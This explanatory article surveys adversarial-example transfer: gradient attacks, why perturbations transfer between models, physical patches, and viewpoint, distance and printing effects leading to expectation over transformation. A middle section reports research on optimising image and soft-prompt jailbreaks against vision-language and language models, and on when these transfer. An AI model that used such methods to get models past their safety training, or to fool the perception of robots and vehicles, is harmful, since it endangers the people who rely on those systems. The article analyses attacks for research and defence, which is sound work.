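# Transferring adversarial examples from 2D images to 3D scenes: why attacks made for one modality weaken in the other

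## What does it mean to carry an adversarial example from an image into a 3D scene?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The classic examples are photographs. The altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) gives it a wrong label, such as "ostrich".

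In those classic experiments, the model receives the altered image as a file, with every pixel exactly as the attacker set it. An attacker has no such access to a robot or a car. Its cameras move around solid objects, its lidar (a laser scanner) measures distances instead of colours, and its software may merge many pictures into one 3D model before classifying anything. Attacks made for flat images become much less effective under these conditions, and attacks made on 3D shapes often transfer just as badly, though the causes differ from case to case.

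### An attack on a single image

Write x for the image, as a long list of colour values, y for its correct label and f for the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ:

x' = x + δ, such that f(x') ≠ y

A perturbation budget limits the size of δ, often by capping the change to any one colour value at ε. In an 8-bit image, where colour values range from 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8.

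Random noise of that size has almost no effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, but computed for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Computing them takes a gradient. Training adjusts a network's weights by working out how the loss, a number that measures error, responds to each weight. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a single step is often enough:

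δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down. Their explanation of why this works is surprisingly plain. Take a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the sum by εmn. The cap ε stays where it is while n grows, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an n of about 150,000. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. The argument depends on the attacker setting every pixel independently, and that is a freedom which a 3D scene mostly takes away.

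An untargeted attack counts any wrong answer as a success, while a targeted attack needs one chosen wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model fails in whichever way the study counts, and the counting rule can move the number a good deal. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a toy turtle with colouring designed to make a classifier output "rifle", and took 100 photographs of it from many sides. The classifier labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave 16 some other wrong label, and got 2 right. That is a success rate of 82% for a targeted attack and 98% for an untargeted one, with the same turtle and the same photographs. (It is also a share of the views of one object, whereas most image studies report a share of different images.)

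Success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to its parameters and gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Without gradients, an attacker can send the model many queries and use its outputs to estimate which changes to the input would help the attack. The attacker can also develop the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it still works on the real target.

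### Early history

NIST traces adversarial examples back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups independently discovered gradient-based attacks. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and framed the task as finding the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen label.

They also reported the first transfer figures for neural networks, which were modest. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, two on one half of the data and the third on the other half. Perturbations made for one network caused a 100% error rate on that network and between 5.1% and 26.2% on the other two, compared with about 2% for random noise of the same strength. Transfer increased but remained uneven when the researchers scaled the perturbations up by roughly two thirds, from a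 strength of 0.06 to 0.1, with error rates on the other networks ranging from 22% to 98%.

Adversarial examples can be very useful to attackers even when they don't transfer reliably. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online, using only the labels it returned. They sent it synthetic images, trained a surrogate model on the labels, and used the surrogate to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them. In a companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured transfer between different kinds of model and found rates from under 1% to almost 90%, depending on the pair.

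### What can carry the alteration

Pixels are only one place to put an attack. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the picture. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) writes it as

I' = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ P

where I is the image, P the patch, and M a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). The patch may look as strange as the attacker likes, so the budget becomes a matter of area instead of faintness. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printable version that works in any scene: with a small sticker on the table, a classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

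An adversarial texture is an altered colouring fixed to the whole surface of an object, as on the turtle. Athalye and colleagues use the fact that, for a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is approximately a weighted sum of texture colours plus a background term. Gradients therefore pass from the picture back to the texture. However, the texture stays fixed while the weights change with every pose.

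A mesh describes a surface as connected triangles, and *MeshAdv* (2018) alters the surface's shape or colouring. A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates, the raw output of lidars and depth cameras. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) attacks these by shifting points slightly or adding new ones near the object, and reports 100% success for shifted points within a limit it treats as acceptable. A radiance field is a function, usually a neural network fitted to photographs, that returns a colour and a density for any point in space and any viewing direction. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small coloured blobs, also fitted to photographs, which a computer can render from new viewpoints.

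### The 3D problem in one formula

Let S be a scene, S' the scene after the attacker has altered it, θ the position and direction of the camera, and R the rendering, the process that turns a scene and a camera into an image. The model's output is then

f(R(S', θ))

and the attacker wants it to be wrong for many values of θ, while S' stays within some budget around S. For a camera in the physical world, R is simply optics. For a lidar, R stands for the laser measurement and produces points instead of pixels.

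The composed form comes from *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), in which Zeng, Liu and colleagues put a renderer in front of ordinary image classifiers and attacked the whole chain. In their notation, θ means the network's weights. They kept the camera still, had full access to the models, and counted any wrong label as a success, so their experiment isolates the change from editing pixels to editing the scene.

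That change alone made attacks much less successful. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, pixel attacks succeeded on 100% of objects, but attacks through the lighting succeeded on 29.6% and attacks through the surface material on 18.9%. On ResNet-34, a deeper network, lighting attacks succeeded on 14.2% and material attacks on 3.4%. Altering the surface normals, the directions the surface faces at each point, worked far better, with 89.3% success on AlexNet and 88.4% on ResNet-34. This is probably because the renderer stores one normal for every pixel, which gives the attacker most of the freedom of a pixel attack. The altered normals need not even match a shape that could exist. Changing lighting, material and normals together raised success to about 94% on AlexNet and 95% on ResNet-34, but the visible change in the picture was then around three times as large as in the pixel attack.

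Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss to coupling, which means that one change to the lighting alters many pixels at once. They also tested this by taking finished pixel perturbations and searching for normals, lighting and material that would produce the same image. They found none. Either no such scene exists or their optimiser could not find it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The formula also doesn't specify how to measure the budget. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu (2018) proposes limiting the changes to lighting and geometry themselves, since these are what change in the world. Zeng and colleagues instead capped the change in the rendered pixels, partly because lighting, colour and position have different units and no obvious common threshold. Athalye and colleagues averaged the visible difference over many rendered views. All three choices are defensible, but there is no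 fixed conversion between 8/255 per pixel and a few millimetres per point, so success rates from different kinds of attack are hard to compare.

### Four crossings

Researchers usually use "transfer" to mean that an attack made for one model also works on another, with the input unchanged. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) divides this into transfer between models, between machine-learning techniques and between tasks. Taking an attack into 3D can also change the input, in three different ways, and the literature often doesn't distinguish these changes from the change of model.

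The most familiar crossing is from one view to many. Here f and S' stay fixed and only θ changes. A perturbation that exists only as a file has no other views, so someone must first print it or paint it onto an object. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed examples still misled a classifier when photographed nearly head-on with a phone, and other work in which standard examples stopped working as the viewpoint varied.

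Going from separate photographs to one reconstruction is a different matter, because the attacker never touches the object. The attacker alters n photographs, each with its own δ, and a reconstruction algorithm G then fits a single scene to all of them:

Ŝ = G(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)

The model receives either the reconstructed scene Ŝ or pictures rendered from it. Each perturbation δ may have worked perfectly on its own photograph. But Ŝ has to fit every photograph using one set of surfaces and colours, so the fitting is likely to remove details that are inconsistent between photographs.

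Moving an attack from pixels to geometry changes the kind of data being attacked. A model that takes point clouds has no colour grid to perturb, and Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* that attackers cannot apply image attacks to such data directly. Their survey sorts attacks by the model's input, so it lists the printed turtle under 2D attacks because the classifier receives a photograph of it. Athalye and colleagues call the same turtle a 3D adversarial object. Anyone comparing "3D attacks" across papers has to check whether "3D" describes the object or the model's input.

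The last transfer is from a known model to an unknown system. In the simple case, another classifier f' replaces f, as in the attack on MetaMind. In a robot or vehicle, a chain of cameras, other sensors, planning software and motors may replace f, and a wrong label within that chain does not necessarily cause a wrong movement.

An attack can survive one of these crossings and fail at another. The turtle kept its effect over a wide range of viewpoints, but its colouring was computed with full access to the classifier it was tested on, so the 82% result is no evidence about an unknown model. The turtle would presumably not fool a lidar-based classifier either, because it has the shape of an ordinary turtle. The MetaMind examples worked on a model whose inside the attackers had never seen, but they were supplied as digital files, with no camera in between. Attacks on real robots often have to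 make several crossings at once. If an experiment changes the viewpoint and the model together and then reports 10% success, readers can't tell which of the two changes weakened the attack.

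## When should an attack made on one model work on another?

When an attack is transferred from one model to another, the altered input stays the same and only the model receiving it changes. Of the four crossings, this one has been studied the longest, and its success rates have varied widely from the start.

It is surprising that attacks transfer at all, because the attacker computes a perturbation from one network's weights, and a second network trained from a different random initialization ends up with quite different weights. If the perturbation still works, the two networks must share some property that the attacker exploited unintentionally. Researchers have looked for this property in the training data, the boundaries between classes and the gradients, and their explanations are mostly compatible.

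### Fragile patterns that both models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, place it in the data. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

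E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some features carry real evidence about the class, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that evidence. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use these fragile features as readily as robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those will mislead both.

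In their main experiment, they took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each image until a standard classifier put it in a wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

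The lower figure is more convincing. With random labels, the network can learn a little from the images' visible content, as Gabriel Goh showed in a response to the paper. With a fixed relabelling, the visible content is consistently paired with a wrong label, so learning from it would have reduced the score, and the network must have learned from the perturbations instead.

The link to transfer rests on a smaller test. Ilyas and colleagues made such a mislabelled set with one network, a ResNet-50, and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones to which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result fits the theory. Preetum Nakkiran, however, constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which no good classifier can be learned, so some adversarial examples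 evidently exploit quirks of a single model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises the wider theory but grants that shared fragile features explain transfer well.

### How many directions two models share

A perturbation of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit is a direction in a 784-dimensional space. The gradient gives the most damaging direction, but others partly aligned with it can also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. At most 1/α² such directions can each achieve a fraction α of the gradient's effect, because the squared cosines between them and the gradient add up to at most 1.

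A simple, fully connected network had 44 such directions per digit on average, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. A random mixture of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Convolutional networks, which are much closer to the models used on photographs, shared far fewer directions. The first had about 15, and only 2 transferred to the second, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected networks.

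They also measured how far a digit must move in the adversarial direction before a network changes its answer, and the average distance was 1.64. In the same direction, a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first network's. The attack moved the image by 5, well past both boundaries. Adding correctly labeled adversarial examples to the second network's training data, known as adversarial training, widened the gap to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop the attack.

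Overshooting of this kind requires a large perturbation. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a length of 5 amounts to about 46 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, while many attacks on photographs are limited to 8. Another search method, which can find smaller perturbations, had a transfer rate of 17%, compared with 95% for the gradient method. An attack that only just succeeds on the surrogate can fail on the target because the two models differ.

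An attacker can make some perturbations without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards the average 7 and images of 7s towards the average 3. This reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39% and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, but that of a convolutional network only from 99.9% to 76%. Their theorem guarantees some success against models whose internal features roughly preserve the direction of the shift, and the convolutional network did not meet that condition.

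Two accurate but fragile models may not share adversarial examples, because they can rely on different evidence even when they do the same task from the same input. The same paper demonstrates this with a linear and a quadratic classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. At first, attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had equal signs in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two to get a perfect predictor. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other.

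### A cosine between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, reduced much of this to one line of algebra. When an attacker adds a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by roughly δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. The attacker doesn't know that gradient and uses the surrogate's instead. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length to ε, the rise is

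Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, cos θ equals 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer, at least while the loss is close to linear. The length ‖∇ℓ‖ depends on the target alone, and a target with steep gradients is vulnerable whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

The formula leaves out how much the loss surface would change if the surrogate were retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. If the change would be large, the attacker is partly optimising against accidents of one training run. In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks transferred better on average from surrogates that were more strongly regularised, meaning trained with a heavier penalty on complicated solutions. Surrogates trained on only 20% of the available data worked about as well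 as those trained on all of it. Strong regularisation also made models harder to attack, so the best surrogates tend to be difficult targets.

This advice has limits. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models of the same type, so their results don't tell an attacker whether to prefer a linear surrogate to a deep one. Their neural networks for digits had two layers of 50 neurons. An attacker who can't see inside the target also can't compute the cosine, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

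Their results on random forests, which are collections of decision trees, are more relevant to 3D. In digit classification, attacks made on most other models worked well on the forests. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such an attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is bound to cross some threshold like this. In malware detection, where the attacker could change only a few features, the forests resisted attacks much better, because a few changes rarely affect all the trees. The kind of change an attacker may make can therefore matter as much as the choice of surrogate, and it differs between pixels and geometry.

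### One function, two sets of coordinates

All of the accounts so far assume that both models receive the same altered input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask what happens if the attack acts further inside the network. Between input and answer, a network turns x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers. In their simplified model, a fixed list of weights w then turns the representation into the output:

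f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take a second network that computes exactly the same outputs but stores its representation in different coordinates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. It cancels when the second network computes its output, so both networks give the same answers. They are like two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with north on the left. A street address leads to the same house on both maps, but moving three centimetres to the right leads to different places.

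A data-space attack changes the input, which corresponds to changing the address. Since the networks agree on every input, they agree on x + δ too, and the attack transfers perfectly. A representation-space attack adds δ to φ(x) instead. This shifts the first network's output by w · δ. If the attacker adds the same δ to the second network's representation, the output becomes

w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ

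and the shift is w · Qδ. For the two shifts to agree whatever δ the attacker picks, Q must leave w unchanged, which an arbitrary Q won't do.

To see how bad the mismatch usually is, suppose Q is a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given length on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R, the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first, is then

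R = w · Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The average of R is zero, and its average size is

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 1024 this is about 0.025, so an attack that moves the first network's output by 40 units moves the second's by about one. Half the time the second output moves in the wrong direction, and a larger perturbation budget cannot correct that.

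The paper describes the damage as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is too strong. The average size falls only as 1/√H: going from 1024 dimensions to 4096 merely halves it, to about 0.012. The exponential belongs to the bound on unusually good transfer,

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

The probability that R reaches a size of 0.1 is therefore at most 1.2% at H = 1024 and about 3 in a billion at H = 4096. Larger representations make strong transfer by chance practically impossible, although weak transfer fades only slowly.

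R is the gradient cosine used by Demontis and colleagues, but computed at the representation instead of the input. The gradients of the two networks' outputs with respect to the representation are w and Qᵀw, and the cosine between them is exactly R. The gradients with respect to the input are identical, so their cosine is 1 even when R is close to 0 and the representation gradients are almost perpendicular.

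Real networks don't compute identical functions, and their representations may not differ by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a more complex treatment. The theorem shows that networks can agree on outputs without having similar internal representations, but how much the representations of trained networks differ has to be measured.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

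One experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some perturbations altered the images, and others altered the representation at a chosen layer. Both types were meant to make the networks classify images of one class as another specified class. The image perturbations were about as successful on other networks as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less. The inner-layer perturbations worked on the attacked networks but had little or no effect on others, though they occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks have presumably diverged least. Attacking up to seven networks at once didn't improve this transfer, and neither did a larger budget.

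The smallest cap on the perturbation in the experiment was 0.25 per value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about 64/255, eight times the usual cap for photographs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the contrast between the two kinds of attack than for the general claim that faint image perturbations transfer well. It also used only twenty images, all from one class.

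For language models, the researchers optimised soft prompts (lists of numbers that enter the model in place of words) to work as jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it has been trained to refuse. The eight models fell into three groups. Models in the same group had representations of equal length, so a soft prompt made for one could be fed to the others. The prompts mostly failed on models they weren't made for, but they were unstable even on the models they were made for, which makes the failures harder to interpret.

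In a second test, Gupta and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on three data sets, saving copies along the way. Soft prompts transferred consistently among the resulting 13 models. These models' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for the independently developed models.

The paper also reports a second similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), on which some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. These scores are consistent with the attack failing to transfer, because CKA compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another, and a rotation such as Q doesn't change that arrangement. High CKA between two models therefore doesn't indicate that a representation-space attack will transfer.

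### Image jailbreaks and vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Many VLMs consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network between them, called a projector or adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 openly available VLMs. For every model they attacked, they found a single image that made it answer a wide range of harmful requests. These images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the one attacked. An image optimised against eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

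They then made the task easier in steps. First they attacked one VLM and tested the image on three near-copies, which started from identical weights and were trained on somewhat more data. The score for harmful and helpful answers on the copies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. When they trained a single VLM for two more rounds through its data, the image's score fell to about 40%, not far above the 30% the model reached without any attack. The attack did not work on a copy trained in two stages instead of one. Transfer came near the maximum only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together, and even then the two-stage model resisted. They don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

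In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that converts images into tokens and processes them in the same stream as words. Their images elicited harmful information for 72.5% of prompts on the attacked models. Gupta and colleagues report that attacks transferred poorly between such models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks fail to transfer where text attacks succeed because text is the real input of a VLM, while a picture acts more like a disturbance of the language model's inner state. In their tests on 16 VLMs, text jailbreaks' success rates on models they weren't made for ranged from 0 to 100% within a single attack, and tended to be higher between VLMs that shared a language model. They trace the failure of image attacks to the projector. Just after it, no two VLMs had similar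 representations of a picture, as measured by cosine similarity. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attack did transfer.

This explanation is plausible but does not follow from the theorem. An image jailbreak changes pixels, and every VLM receives the same pixels, so by the paper's definition it is a data-space attack and would work on both of two functionally identical VLMs. It counts as a representation-space attack only if the language model is treated as the actual network and everything before it as preprocessing. The results on inputs to the language model are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The paper's abstract attributes the transfer in those results to aligned representations after the projector, but the cosine measurement found no alignment there. Chameleon has no projector of this kind,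 and the paper suggests that Chameleon's image representations are dissimilar too but does not test this.

Other researchers report that altered images do transfer between VLMs, in some cases to models whose internals they could not see. Gupta and colleagues list several such papers, including a 2025 one by Kai Hu and colleagues on black-box VLMs. These reports don't contradict the failures to transfer, because the attacks have different goals. A universal jailbreak has to override the model's safety training for requests that the attacker hasn't seen. An attack on perception only has to make the model misdescribe the image, for example by calling a dog a cat, and the language model can still work as intended.

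The surrogate can also differ. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised through whole VLMs, but an attack on perception needs only an image encoder. The attacker alters a picture until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a picture of something else. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of attacks that need only the target's image encoder. Using a public encoder in place of the target's makes this a transfer attack, which should succeed to the extent that both encoders rely on the same fragile features. It would then resemble attacks on the image classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues, where transfer is common. This is a reasonable guess, not a measured result, and Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference is decisive. Choosing a goal other than jailbreaking does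 not guarantee transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Luke Bailey and colleagues tried optimising images for other purposes on two VLMs together, and those images also failed to transfer.

Studies differ just as much in what they count as success. Schaeffer and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. Ai and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the VLM's text differs from its text for the clean picture, and a targeted one only if the text matches a preset sentence exactly. Yet their algorithm stops once a similarity score passes a threshold, which is a looser test. The definition can even determine whether a result counts as successful transfer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made images that increased the toxicity of other models' answers. Gupta and colleagues list this as a case of successful transfer, while Schaeffer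 and colleagues note that it falls short of a full jailbreak. A high success rate on a closed VLM is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks transfer, unless the study specifically measured jailbreaks.

### Applying the theorem to 2D and 3D encoders

None of these experiments includes a 3D model. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues might explain why attacks fail between an image encoder and, for example, a point-cloud encoder, but the paper doesn't test this.

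The theorem applies only in part to attacks that cross from images to 3D scenes. Its result that data-space attacks transfer requires a common input, and a colour grid and a list of coordinates have none, so only the half about representations applies. If the two encoders were trained separately, their feature coordinates have no reason to match, and an attack found in the features of one should do little when added to the features of the other. If the 3D encoder was trained to reproduce the image encoder's features, Q would be close to the identity, and by the same algebra the attack should transfer. A robot model fine-tuned from a public VLM might be another favourable case for the attacker, like the 13 relatives of one Llama model, but transfer is not assured, since the VLM that received two more rounds of training became nearly immune.

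A shared input format doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer, either. Point-cloud classifiers all take lists of coordinates, but attacks rarely transfer from one to another. The quadratic classifier with its two telltale pixels suggests that this may be because models can base their outputs on different parts of the same data.

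## Why does an image that fools a model from one viewpoint fail from others?

Even if the attacker has full access to the target model and doesn't need a surrogate, an altered image can stop fooling the model once someone prints it and a camera moves around it. Each camera position turns the same print into different pixels, and the attacker computed the perturbation for only one position.

### Distance and tilt

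Take a flat patch of width W at a distance d from the camera, turned away from it by an angle φ. If F is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels, the patch appears about

F · W · cos φ / d

pixels wide. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a 20 cm patch facing the camera is 160 pixels wide at 1 m and 32 pixels wide at 5 m. If it then turns by 60 degrees, it is only 16 pixels across, though still 32 pixels high.

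If the patch consists of 160 by 160 printed cells, each with an independent colour, then at 1 m every cell gets one pixel. At 5 m, each pixel covers a block of 5 by 5 cells and records roughly their average. Independent variations partly cancel when averaged, and their typical size falls with the square root of the number of cells, so averaging 25 cells makes the detail about five times weaker. With the tilt as well, each pixel covers 50 cells and the detail is about seven times weaker. Many systems enlarge the picture before classifying it, but this doesn't restore the lost detail.

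This calculation holds only for fine detail in which neighbouring cells have unrelated colours. If all 25 cells in a block had the same colour, their average would be that colour, and the pattern would keep its full contrast wherever blocks and pixels lined up. Coarse patterns therefore lose less contrast with distance, but the attacker can choose only 1,024 block colours here instead of 25,600 cell colours. Tilt distorts both fine and coarse patterns because the edge nearer the camera appears larger than the far edge.

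Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. While optimising a patch to hide people from a detector (a model that finds and labels objects in a picture), they kept regrouping its pixels into areas of uniform colour. The resulting patches worked better than earlier designs, both as digital files and when shown on a screen in front of a camera. The researchers also cite earlier findings that allowing more and smaller areas makes an attack stronger but more fragile.

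### Printing, light and the camera

In the first systematic test with a camera, adversarial images still fooled the classifier surprisingly often. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier they had attacked. They reported the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. For single-step perturbations, the rate was 12.5% with a budget of 16/255 and 61.1% with a budget of 2/255.

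The attacks that reduced accuracy most on digital images lost more of their effect when the images were printed and photographed. One method took many small steps towards the class that the classifier considered least likely. With a budget of 16/255, it reduced accuracy to 1% on the digital images but only to 60% on the photographs, compared with 71% for photographs of unaltered images. The single-step attack left accuracy at about 36% both before and after printing. Kurakin and colleagues also selected images that the classifier had got wrong with at least 80% confidence, expecting these to be the most likely to keep fooling it. For the many-step methods, more of these images stopped fooling the classifier than in a random selection. They suggest this is probably because such confidence depends on precise combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

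Their setup removed most of the viewpoint problem. The camera pointed almost straight at the page, and software used codes printed in the corners to correct the perspective and crop each image at its original size. The experiment therefore measures how printing, indoor light and a phone camera affect a perturbation.

To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues applied some of them digitally to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made with two of the methods and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the examples made with many-step methods. This makes sense because a brightness change shifts all pixel values together and preserves the differences between neighbours, while blur averages those differences away.

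Real lighting is less uniform than a digital brightness setting, and it affects the model as well as the attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a printed patch became less effective as the light increased through five levels. Poor light can also help an attacker. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on roadside infrastructure, reports that poor light alone cut the detectors' reliable range by 2 to 5 m, and that the attack made them fail at even shorter distances.

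Printing and photographing an adversarial pattern also change how it looks. Athalye and colleagues reported that even good colour 3D printers missed the intended colours by a wide margin, and they allowed for errors of up to 30% in each colour channel when they designed their turtle. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that simulated distant patterns look different from real ones. Their simulation therefore shrinks the pattern and also adds atmospheric haze and the filters cameras use to sharpen and recolour pictures.

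### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that moving cameras defeat such attacks. A car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances as the car approaches, and they expected an altered sign to fool the detector only within a small range of those distances. A majority vote over the video frames would then identify the sign correctly.

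They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with a very large perturbation budget of 51/255, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with a many-step method. At 1.5 m it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. They also fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but otherwise treated altered and unaltered signs alike.

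The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their method of attacking the detector was not ideal, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign. In one of their own tests, a coarser pattern made for a traffic-sign classifier had a larger effect at the longer distance, reducing detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. That batch had only 30 signs, so the drop at 1.5 m was from nine detected signs to two, but the result does suggest that a pattern can work best at a distance other than the shortest.

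Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He showed a picture of a cat that a classifier labeled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. In a picture 299 pixels wide, the usual input size for that classifier, this moves the outer edge by about 0.3 pixels. Averaging over distant cells can't explain why so small a shift defeated the attack, so the perturbation must have depended on the exact position of the pixel grid.

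But Lu and colleagues had tested only perturbations designed for a single view, and had asked whether better ones were possible. Athalye optimised the cat picture over many random enlargements at once, then added rotations, shifts and noise. The resulting picture kept its wrong label under all of them.

### Expectation over transformation

The method behind that picture is expectation over transformation (EOT). Let T be a collection of possible changes of view, with a probability for each, and let t(x') be what the model receives when change t acts on the altered input x'. Athalye and colleagues look for the x' that maximises

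E over t from T of [ log P(target | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen class, averaged over the views. The second penalises the difference d between the altered and original objects as they appear in the model's input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The exact average over all views is intractable, so the algorithm samples a few at random at each step and updates x' using the average of their gradients. For a 3D object, t includes rendering it in a random pose.

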